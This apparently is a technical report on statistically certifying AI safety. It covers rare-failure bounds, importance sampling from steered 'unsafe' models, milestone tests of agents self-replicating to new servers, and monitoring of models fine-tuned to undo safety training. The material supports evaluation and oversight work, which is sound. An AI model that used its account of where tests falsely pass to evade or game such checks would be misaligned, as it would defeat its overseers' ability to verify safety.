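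Short runs hide failures when a failure means that the agent completes a harmful task, and this can lead to a false pass. But if the test is whether the agent finishes a useful task, short runs create failures. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of how to detect agents' behavior from their logs, 59 of the 71 problems that the model nemotron-3-ultra missed were runs that had hit a limit.

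More tokens don't improve results on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model in AISI's tests stopped improving within its usual budget. An evaluator can therefore run a pilot to find where success stops rising, and set the limit for the certification runs there. The pilot needs repeated runs at each limit. In the same study of agents' logs, nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 of 30 problems on its first pass with the standard limits, and 27 on each of two later passes under the same limits. A single pass at each setting would have suggested that longer limits help, even though most of the difference was variation between runs.

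## What can be certified when failures are very rare?

A budget of 153 runs is enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 1% rate, but some failures matter at far lower rates. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. For coding agents that use 426,000 tokens a run, that comes to about 1.3 trillion tokens. If the runs are short and cost about 0.3 cents each, as in the AgentAssay experiments, three million would cost about $9,000, but the three billion needed to rule out a rate of one in a billion would cost about $9 million.

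### Why stopping early doesn't remove the cost

A test that certifies a system after n clean runs can rule out a failure rate p only if n is at least about ln(1/alpha)/p, as in the zero-failure plan. This holds whatever the test does after a failure. Even a perfect system can't pass sooner, because clean runs are the only evidence it can produce. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general limit, which covers the average length of tests with randomized stopping rules, as long as they always certify a perfect system in the end.

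Three million runs is the minimum, and a plan of that length rejects good systems as often as the 59-run plan does. To pass 93% of systems that fail once in five million runs, the evaluator needs the equivalent of the 153-run plan, about 7.75 million runs with at most three failures. A sequential test can use fewer runs on average, but by the Kullback-Leibler formula, no test with error limits of 5% and 10% can average fewer than about five million runs on such a system.

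### From a rate per run to failures in deployment

The expected number of failures in a deployment is the failure rate times the number of runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each query. Such a model produces one harmful output a day on average and has a 63% chance of producing at least one each day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. The table uses both volumes.

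| Failure rate | Clean runs needed to rule it out | Expected daily failures at 1 million runs a day | Expected daily failures at 2.5 billion runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 | 2,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 | 2.5 |

To show that a deployment will produce fewer than one failure on average, an evaluator needs about three times as many failure-free runs as the deployment will contain. For a widely used model, no test before release can be that long.

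### What aircraft software taught

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement in civil aviation was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They therefore considered the requirement reasonable, but saw no way to show that complex software met it.

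In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to observe a very rare failure in testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait an average of 114 years.

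Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the improvement testers see as they fix bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But checking for independence requires measuring how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in ten million hours. A century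 of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as the two copies of one language model did.

Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of which they found appealing. Regulators could lower the requirement to a level that testing can verify, or give up on measuring reliability by experiment.

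Littlewood and Strigini asked how much other evidence could add. They calculated that after a long period without failures, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect only an even chance of another equally long one. A good record with earlier projects helps little, because ten successes in ten projects still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short. Proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the software rather than to its behavior in the real world. Combining this evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the requirements.

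One practical answer was to design the wider system so that its safety didn't depend on such a claim. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection. For an AI agent, a separate control might be human approval of large payments. The agent's certificate could then be limited to a failure rate that testing can demonstrate.

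In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, so doubts about the test setup and the grader mattered more. They also stressed, as they had not in 1993, that good engineering practice and proofs are evidence that software has no faults at all, rather than that it fails at some particular low rate. Such evidence suits the ordinary code around a language model better than the model itself, because the model gives almost any text some chance of appearing.

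### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Several newer methods reach lower rates with fewer runs by adding an assumption. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws responses from a second model that fails more often and corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues create this second model by steering the first one, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activations so that it refuses less often. Each harmful response x from the unsafe version then counts as a fraction of a failure:

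w(x) = (probability of x under the tested model) / (probability of x under the unsafe version).

The sum of these weights, divided by the number of responses, estimates the tested model's failure rate. If 200 of 1,000 responses are harmful and their weights average 0.0005, the estimate is one in 10,000. With direct sampling, the evaluator would need about 10,000 responses to see one failure.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the prompts harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per prompt, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the prompts. Importance sampling matched the rates from these large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000. The comparison excluded prompts that drew no harmful answer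 in 10,000 responses, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at much lower rates.

For a certificate, the unsafe version has to cover every way in which the tested model can fail. If it makes every harmful response at least 1,000 times as probable, 2,995 harmless responses from it would rule out a failure rate of one in a million for the tested model. But if steering leaves one kind of harmful response as rare as before, a sample of this size will probably miss it, and the results will not show that anything was missed. Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model into the unsafe one, which keeps every response possible and makes the estimate right on average. Being right on average is a weak guarantee for rare events, because direct sampling also has this property, yet 1,000 runs of a system that fails once in a million will show a failure rate of zero 99.9% of the time.

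The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and each estimate applies to only one prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the prompts 25 times without trying to make them more effective, the rates changed by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one rewording of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the rate from an estimated one in about a million to 19%. A certificate for real use therefore needs a representative sample of prompts.

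Liu and colleagues use a method that needs no second model. It generates many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies texts in promising groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor, but single estimates are then erratic. The error-bar calculation assumes many parallel texts.

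At the lowest rates, such estimators can give results that are too low or too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several on transformers with one to four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, so it returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the probability. Their own method was usually less biased, but it relies on a fitted model of those activations. They point out that an overestimate may be preferable in a safety audit, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

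### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave in a deployment far larger than the test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. These probabilities differ between prompts even when no answer in the test shows the behavior, and the highest ones tend to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows.

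The method converts each probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory suggests that the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows

ln(share above ψ) ≈ b − cψ

when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit b and c to the ten highest scores in the test. The forecast for the riskiest of n prompts is then ψ = (ln n + b)/c.

So −ln q shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a failure probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of one in 10,000. Then −ln q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the pattern holds, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

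In the main experiments, Claude models received prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling answers. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had larger errors.

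The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are not confidence bounds, which should be too low at most 5% of the time. The largest deployment in the experiments was about 1,000 times the size of the test, and the prompts in both came from the same source. An evaluator who extrapolates further has to assume that the pattern continues and that users will not change their behavior. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to extrapolating from moderate to very high reliability.

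Importance sampling can supply the probabilities for such forecasts. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of a set of reworded prompts to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the predictions covered only about twice as many prompts as the estimates, so Angell and colleagues tested the forecast over a much shorter range than Jones and colleagues did.

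### Proving part of the input space safe

For ordinary software, evaluators can sometimes replace most of the sampling with proof. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, give the example of a safety monitor that an automated solver can prove correct on all inputs below 50. The evaluator then needs to sample only the remaining inputs, which make up about 0.57% of use.

If the unproved part makes up a share w of use, ruling out an overall failure rate p takes about w × ln(1/alpha)/p clean runs, all drawn from that part. For the safety monitor, ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 17,000 runs instead of three million. If w is below p, the evaluator needs no runs.

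Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, splits the input space into regions, then repeatedly samples a region or tries to prove it safe, depending on which should reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the computation required. Its confidence intervals remain valid whenever it stops. They account for random error in the sampled regions and the total share of regions neither sampled nor proved safe. On 126 programs from a software-verification competition, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59, compared with 51 for a method that used only proofs. Its advantage over plain sampling depends on how rare failures are. In one series of tests, plain sampling was more efficient once the measured rate rose above about 1%.

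The method assumes a deterministic program and a known distribution of inputs. If real users enter values of 50 or more ten times as often as assumed, the same 17,000 clean runs rule out only failure rates above one in 100,000. DiSE also handles only whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic, so it can't prove anything about a large language model. It could help certify the fixed code that limits what an agent may do, such as a rule that blocks payments above a certain amount.

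### Testing a dangerous task one milestone at a time

Some evaluations test whether an agent could complete a long, dangerous task, such as copying itself to new servers. Here the agent's success counts as the failure that a certificate must rule out. Complete successes may be too rare to observe, so evaluators divide the task into milestones. They set up the situation the agent would face at the start of each milestone, then let it try several times. A response is clean if the agent does not pass the milestone.

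Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyze a 2024 evaluation of Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On a task with four milestones, both models failed all ten attempts at each one. The researchers ask how many attempts an agent with such a record could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might reach 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. They use a confidence level of 97.5%, stricter than the 95% in the running example.

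The first step is to find which success probabilities are compatible with 40 clean responses. At this confidence level, the four probabilities must satisfy

[(1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)]^10 ≥ 0.025.

Under this limit, the chance of passing four milestones in a row is highest when all four probabilities equal 8.8%, which gives 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600. An evaluator running the whole task would need about 61,000 clean runs to establish the same bound. The milestone test needs only 40 short runs because it assumes that the four probabilities multiply.

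The chance of success then depends heavily on what happens after an unsuccessful attempt. If the agent must restart the whole task, it can succeed only by passing all four milestones in a row. In B attempts, such a streak can begin at B − 3 places, so the chance of success is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact computer calculation raises that limit to 185 attempts.

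If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, not necessarily in a row. At 8.8% per attempt, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is ten. With the same chance of success per attempt, an agent that keeps its progress would almost certainly finish the task within 169 attempts. At 95% confidence, the limit is 371 attempts if the agent restarts and 12 if it keeps its progress.

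The gap widens for larger deployments. For a task with k milestones and B attempts, the number of clean responses needed to keep the chance of completion below ε is roughly

- ln(1/alpha) × (B/ε)^(1/k) if every unsuccessful attempt restarts the task
- ln(1/alpha) × B/(k! × ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress.

With four milestones, a million attempts and a limit of one in 10,000, the best certificates in the paper need about 1,200 clean responses if every attempt starts over and 16 million if progress carries over. Tasks with a few checkpoints fall between these two figures. An evaluator who doesn't know whether an agent can save its work should use the larger figure, since files, stolen passwords and running servers can all outlast an unsuccessful attempt.

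Both limits assume that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before, and that the agent cannot reach the goal without passing the milestones. The milestone test does not check these assumptions. The first could be false if the agent learns from earlier attempts or reaches a milestone in a better position than the evaluators prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

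A hidden common cause can also invalidate the multiplication. Suppose an agent has the right approach in 8.8% of deployments and passes every milestone in those, but passes none in the rest. If the evaluators start each test afresh, the agent passes each milestone 8.8% of the time, as in the calculation above. But its chance of completing the whole task is 8.8% instead of one in 16,600, and it needs only four attempts. Some tests of the complete task would help detect such a large discrepancy, since 40 independent runs would include at least one success 97.5% of the time. But those 40 runs would probably include no success if the true rate were one in 1,000, which is still about 17 times the calculated bound.

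## Which error rates should a safety threshold carry?

For a real safety threshold, the evaluator has to choose the null hypothesis first, then replace the illustrative limits of 5% on false passes and 10% on false fails.

### The burden of proof

A statistical test keeps its starting hypothesis unless the results contradict it. Suppose a system completes 20 runs without a failure. If the starting hypothesis is that the system fails at least 5% of the time, it gets no certificate, because a system with a 5% failure rate would complete 20 clean runs 36% of the time. If the starting hypothesis is that the system fails at most 1% of the time, it passes, because 20 clean runs contain no evidence against that hypothesis.

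If the null hypothesis is that the system is safe, a small test is very easy to pass. At the usual 5% level, rejecting a failure rate of 1% takes two failures in 20 runs, so a system with a 5% failure rate passes 74% of the time. With 153 runs, rejection takes five failures, and the same system passes 11.5% of the time. A developer who pays for such a test therefore has a reason to keep it short. If the null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, the incentive is reversed, because a test that is too short can never produce a certificate.

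With enough runs, the verdict doesn't depend on the starting hypothesis. A plan of 181 runs that allows up to four failures is enough, because it keeps both error rates below 5%.

Whether 20 clean runs are enough also depends on the threshold. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a protocol for AI evaluations and includes a check for false positives. None of 20 components in a control group triggered a signal, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false positive rate. This confirmed safety under the 20% tolerance set in advance, but it would not have met a tolerance of 5%.

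### Why "no significant difference" is not a certificate

Developers often compare a new version with an old one and report no significant difference. This puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects a problem. Suppose the failure rate has risen from 1% to 5%, and the evaluator runs each version 100 times. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives a nonsignificant result about 81% of the time.

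*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends an equivalence test for uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do something harmful. The evaluator sets the largest tolerable difference beforehand and has to show that the true difference is smaller. If only an increase matters, the upper confidence bound on the increase has to be below that limit.

The paper also argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and calls for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When the null hypothesis is "no uplift", power is the chance of catching a dangerous model, so this requirement limits false passes to 5%. For the same reason, the paper warns that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks. Such corrections make false passes more common when the null hypothesis is "safe", but rarer when it is "unsafe".

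### Deriving the limits from costs

Let L be the harm from a false pass, F the cost of a false fail, c the price of a run, and w the share of candidates that are unacceptable. If every candidate fails either 1% or 5% of the time, the expected cost per candidate is

w × alpha × L + (1 − w) × beta × F + c × average number of runs.

If the number of runs is fixed, the evaluator can reduce one error rate only by increasing the other. The next table shows the trade-off for 153 runs when 20% of candidates are unacceptable.

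| Failures tolerated | False passes (5% system) | False fails (1% system) | Cheapest if a false pass costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 19.8% | 16 to 81 times as much as a false fail |
| 3 | 4.9% | 6.9% | 3 to 16 times as much |
| 4 | 11.5% | 1.9% | 0.6 to 3 times as much |

An evaluator who can buy more runs can reduce both errors. When both are small, an SPRT needs about ln(1/alpha)/KL runs to pass an acceptable system, where KL is the divergence of 0.0247 between 1% and 5%. Lowering alpha by 1% of its value therefore adds about 0.01/KL runs for each acceptable candidate, and it saves 1% of the expected harm from false passes. The extra runs stop being worthwhile when the two amounts are equal, which gives

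best alpha ≈ c × (1 − w) / (w × L × KL).

| Price of a run | Harm of a false pass | Share unacceptable | Best alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 million | 20% | 0.16% |
| $10 | $10 million | 20% | 0.016% |
| $100 | $1 million | 20% | 1.6% |
| $10 | $1 million | 50% | 0.04% |
| $10 | $1 million | 2% | 2.0% |

In an uncapped sequential test with small error rates, the loss from a false fail mainly determines beta, so it doesn't appear in this formula. A stricter alpha requires fairly few extra runs. In the first row, an acceptable system needs about 260 runs to pass, compared with about 120 at an alpha of 5%.

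By the same reasoning, the running example's limits of 5% on false passes and 10% on false fails minimize the expected cost if a false pass costs about $30,000 and a false fail about $2,700, assuming that 20% of candidates are unacceptable and each run costs $10. If a false pass could cause millions of dollars in harm, a 5% limit is far too lenient. These figures use the full Kullback-Leibler formulas because the error rates are too large for the approximation.

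These figures only show the order of magnitude, since nobody can price a catastrophe precisely. A very low alpha is also more sensitive to grader errors. A plan that requires 171 clean runs passes a system with a 5% failure rate 0.016% of the time. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, that rises about sixfold, to 0.09%, while the false pass rate of the 59-run plan only roughly doubles. An evaluator who wants a very small alpha therefore has to spend money on the grader as well as on runs.

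### How many certificates are wrong?

A buyer wants to know how often a certified system is unacceptable, which alpha alone doesn't show. Suppose 20% of candidates are unacceptable, alpha is 5% and power is 90%. Of 1,000 candidates, 10 of the 200 unacceptable ones and 720 of the 800 acceptable ones pass, so about 1.4% of certified systems are unacceptable.

Low power makes this worse, because fewer good systems pass while the number of false passes stays the same.

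| Power | Wrong certificates if 20% of candidates are unacceptable | If 50% are | If 90% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 55% | 2.2% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |

The 59-run plan has 55% power. In the last row, good and bad systems pass equally often, so the certificate carries no information even though the test stays within its alpha. The 20-run test whose null hypothesis is "safe" is almost as uninformative. It passes 74% of unacceptable systems and 98% of acceptable ones, so if 20% of candidates are unacceptable, 16% of those that pass are unacceptable.

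### The safety margin

Alpha covers only sampling error in the test, not the difference between the test and real use, where attackers may write better prompts and developers may add tools. Lowering alpha can't fix this. If a system fails 3% of the time in the test and 6% in use, a longer test against a 5% limit will pass it more reliably.

If a system may fail more often in use than in testing, the test should use a lower unacceptable failure rate than the policy does. Suppose a policy forbids failure rates of 10% or more in use, and the evaluator thinks real conditions could double the tested rate. The unacceptable rate in the test should then be 5%. With an acceptable rate of 1%, ruling out 10% takes 46 runs with at most one failure, while ruling out 5% takes 153 runs.

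Choosing the right size for the margin requires a judgment about the world that statistics can't supply. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why the margin is hard to estimate for dangerous capabilities. A model that completes a task has shown that it has the ability, so a test establishes a lower bound on what it can do. Protective measures have to go beyond that bound, but nobody knows how far.

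*Safety Cases* (2024) calls for a large margin in any argument that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because later improvements such as better scaffolds could make it dangerous. UK AISI writes that confidence in such an argument should fall as results approach the threshold. The margin also has to cover progress between tests because, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, evaluators can't test constantly.

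### Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

The burden of proof matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, because one success proves that a model can do something, while repeated failures prove little. Kaur calculates that if a procedure has a 1% chance of producing a false finding, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the capability exists by 100, whereas finding nothing barely changes the odds when the behavior is rare.

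*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a safety threshold, runs the model on n independent attempts and counts the successes. The starting hypothesis is that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold. Since a success at the dangerous task counts as a failure here, the exact test is the one behind the Clopper-Pearson bound.

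The paper also derives power curves, which show how the chance of certifying a model depends on its true rate. For a threshold of 5%, two of the fixed plans have these curves:

| True rate | 59 runs, none tolerated | 153 runs, three tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 93% |
| 2% | 30% | 63% |
| 3% | 17% | 32% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

With 20 runs, the chance is zero at every true rate. A developer can use such a curve to check whether a planned test has a reasonable chance of supporting the claim.

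Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential version, which is based on the SPRT, gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. In the running example, the SPRT saves 31% for a system at the acceptable rate, which is broadly consistent with that figure. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide corrections for claims about several capabilities at once.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the policy claims that accompanied them. The published attempts couldn't rule out the capabilities at the relevant rates, though the models may not have had them. For instance, ten unsuccessful attempts at a task only show that the success rate is below 26%.

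### What official guidance and developers specify

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable risk tiers and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak testing methods and for improvements after the test. The code also requires rigorous evaluations, and its glossary suggests showing rigor through large enough samples, measures of significance and power, and repeated runs under different conditions. The code doesn't specify a number of runs, a confidence level or a stopping rule. It requires developers to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but these are for reading and are too few to estimate a rate.

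The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission was due to start enforcing in August 2026.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, UK and EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators run each item several times, choose the number of items by power analysis where possible, and report uncertainty. It too leaves the number of runs, the confidence level and the stopping rule to the evaluator. Its scope is narrower than certification, since it mainly covers automated tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how models tend to behave, of safeguards and of agents.

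The network also recommends using separate items for tuning prompts and settings and for producing the final result. It suggests starting with 20% to 30% of the items reserved for the final test. With 200 items, this leaves 40 to 60, and only the top of that range is enough for the 59-run plan. The network notes that the number of items in each set matters more than the percentages. For a certificate, the evaluator should first reserve enough items for the final test.

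US guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft for public comment in January 2026, with sections on setting objectives, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. The network refers readers to this draft for more detail.

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) presents Miller's work on error bars as recommendations to the research community. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed, and lists "pass@5" results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. This is more cautious than a single attempt, but a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts still fails all five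 59% of the time. For a single task, five failed attempts give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the model's success rate.

### False passes over successive versions

A developer may release a new version every few weeks, and each one brings another chance of a false pass. If ten successive versions all have a failure rate of 5% and each is tested afresh with an alpha of 5%, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, rising to 64% after 20 versions. This can happen even if each version is tested only once, for example when a developer makes a series of small fixes that don't solve the problem.

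If the evaluator makes a separate promise for each certificate, an alpha of 5% for each version is enough. If the evaluator promises at most a 5% chance of any false certificate over the life of a product, the versions have to share that 5%. The evaluator can give version k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 1, so the evaluator doesn't have to know how many versions there will be. The first version gets an alpha of 2.5% and needs 72 clean runs, the second gets 0.83% and needs 94, and the tenth gets 0.045% and needs 151.

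The risk is lower when only some versions are unacceptable. If 20% are unacceptable and the developer submits 26 versions a year, an alpha of 5% produces about one false certificate every four years.

A certificate lapses when the system, the tasks or the grader changes, because the failure rate it describes depends on all three. The EU code has a similar rule for risk reports. Developers have to update a report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change the model's capabilities, or if serious incidents undermine the original reasoning. If the change is deliberate, they have to update the report before putting the changed model on the market. They also have to update reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, behavior and permitted actions have not changed.

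The code has a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests, within a "negligible" margin of error. Finding no significant difference on a small test doesn't meet this condition, because the test's margin of error is large.

### Detecting a change in behavior

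A provider may also change a model without announcing it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a betting test that an outside auditor can run through the model's public interface. The auditor sends the same prompts to the certified version and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer on a property such as toxicity. The test trains a small neural network on earlier scores to tell the versions apart, then uses it to bet on the next pair.

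Suppose the network assigns +0.2 to the old version's score and −0.2 to the new one's. The test then multiplies the auditor's capital by 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4. To tolerate small changes, the test divides this factor by e^ε, where ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the factor falls to 1.33. The test reports a change when the capital reaches 20, which limits false alarms to 5% however long the auditor keeps testing.

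Richter and colleagues trained three small models to undo their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The test's null hypothesis is "no change", so the absence of an alarm can't renew a certificate. It will almost never report a change in the first few prompts, and even after 2,000 prompts it missed about a fifth of the subtlest changes. It suits continuous monitoring between certifications, with an alarm triggering a new certification test. The distribution of scores could also change very little while a rare, serious failure becomes much more common.

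### Re-running only what a change affects

When an update changes only part of a system, old logs can replace some of the new runs. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) considers an agent whose actions pass through a gate, which is software that blocks actions with a high risk score. To assess a stricter gate, the evaluator replays each logged run up to the first point where the new gate would act differently. If there is no such point, the old result stands. If the new gate would end the run, the log shows what happened until then, and the company states in advance how to score a stopped run. If the agent could try something else after a refusal, the log can't show what it would do, so the evaluator restores a saved copy of the environment and runs the agent from that point.

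Testing only the runs that a change affects can save many runs. Suppose a change affects 10% of runs and the log establishes that the other 90% never fail. To show that the overall failure rate is below 5%, the evaluator only needs to show that fewer than half of the affected runs fail. If 10% of them fail, the overall rate is 1%. By the Kullback-Leibler formula, a test with the usual error limits then needs at least 6.5 partial runs on average, compared with 96 full ones. This calculation assumes that restored runs behave exactly like live ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that if restoration errors could hide the whole gap between the true rate and the limit, no number of restored runs is enough.

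They tested the method on two gates, using a log of 7,200 runs. Under a rule they set in advance, a gate could pass only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its harm rate was at most 25% and the one-sided 95% lower bound on its task success rate was at least 37%.

| Gate | Harm rate possible from the log alone | Estimate after partial reruns | Harm rate in live runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
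| 1 | 24.4%–34.5% | 27.9% | 28.8% | Decline |
| 2 | 10.0%–45.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | Approve |

The log alone was not enough to decide either case. Adding the reruns led to the same two decisions as live testing, with 15% as many calls to the agent as the full live tests. The reruns used about half as many calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions, which is the fairer comparison. Neither figure includes the calls made to collect the original log.

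The saving disappears when the model changes. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log was no help in certifying it, and a new model needs a full certification test. The method also fails if the agent behaves differently because it knows about the change. When the prompt mentioned the gate, the agent gave up more often than the replay predicted.

### What a certification plan should fix in advance

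Preregistration means settling the plan before testing starts. The International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations, and its version includes reviewing a draft of the results report before anyone connects the model to be tested. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that government institutes store such plans securely and have independent experts review them, since plans for testing dangerous capabilities can be sensitive. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organizes its advice into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. A certification plan has to record decisions about all four, as in the example in the table.

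| Item | Entry in the running example |
|---|---|
| System | Exact model version, settings, scaffold, tools and token allowance per run |
| Tasks | Source population, random draw, one run per task, no tasks from the pilot |
| Failure | Scoring rule, grader, evidence of the grader's sensitivity, treatment of runs that exhaust their allowance |
| Void runs | Error codes that void a run whether it passed or failed |
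| Policy threshold and margin | 10% in use, halved to 5% for the test, with reasons |
| Acceptable rate | 1% |
| Error limits | 5% false passes and 10% false fails, with the costs and base rate behind them |
| Test | SPRT with pass and fail boundaries of 18 and 0.105, checked after every run |
| Maximum length | 231 runs |
| Unresolved result | No certificate; any follow-up test and its share of alpha stated now |
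| Retests and new versions | What counts as a new version, how many attempts it gets, whether versions share alpha |
| Report | All runs, failures, void runs and earlier attempts, whatever the verdict |
| Expiry | A fixed date, or earlier if the system, tasks or grader changes |
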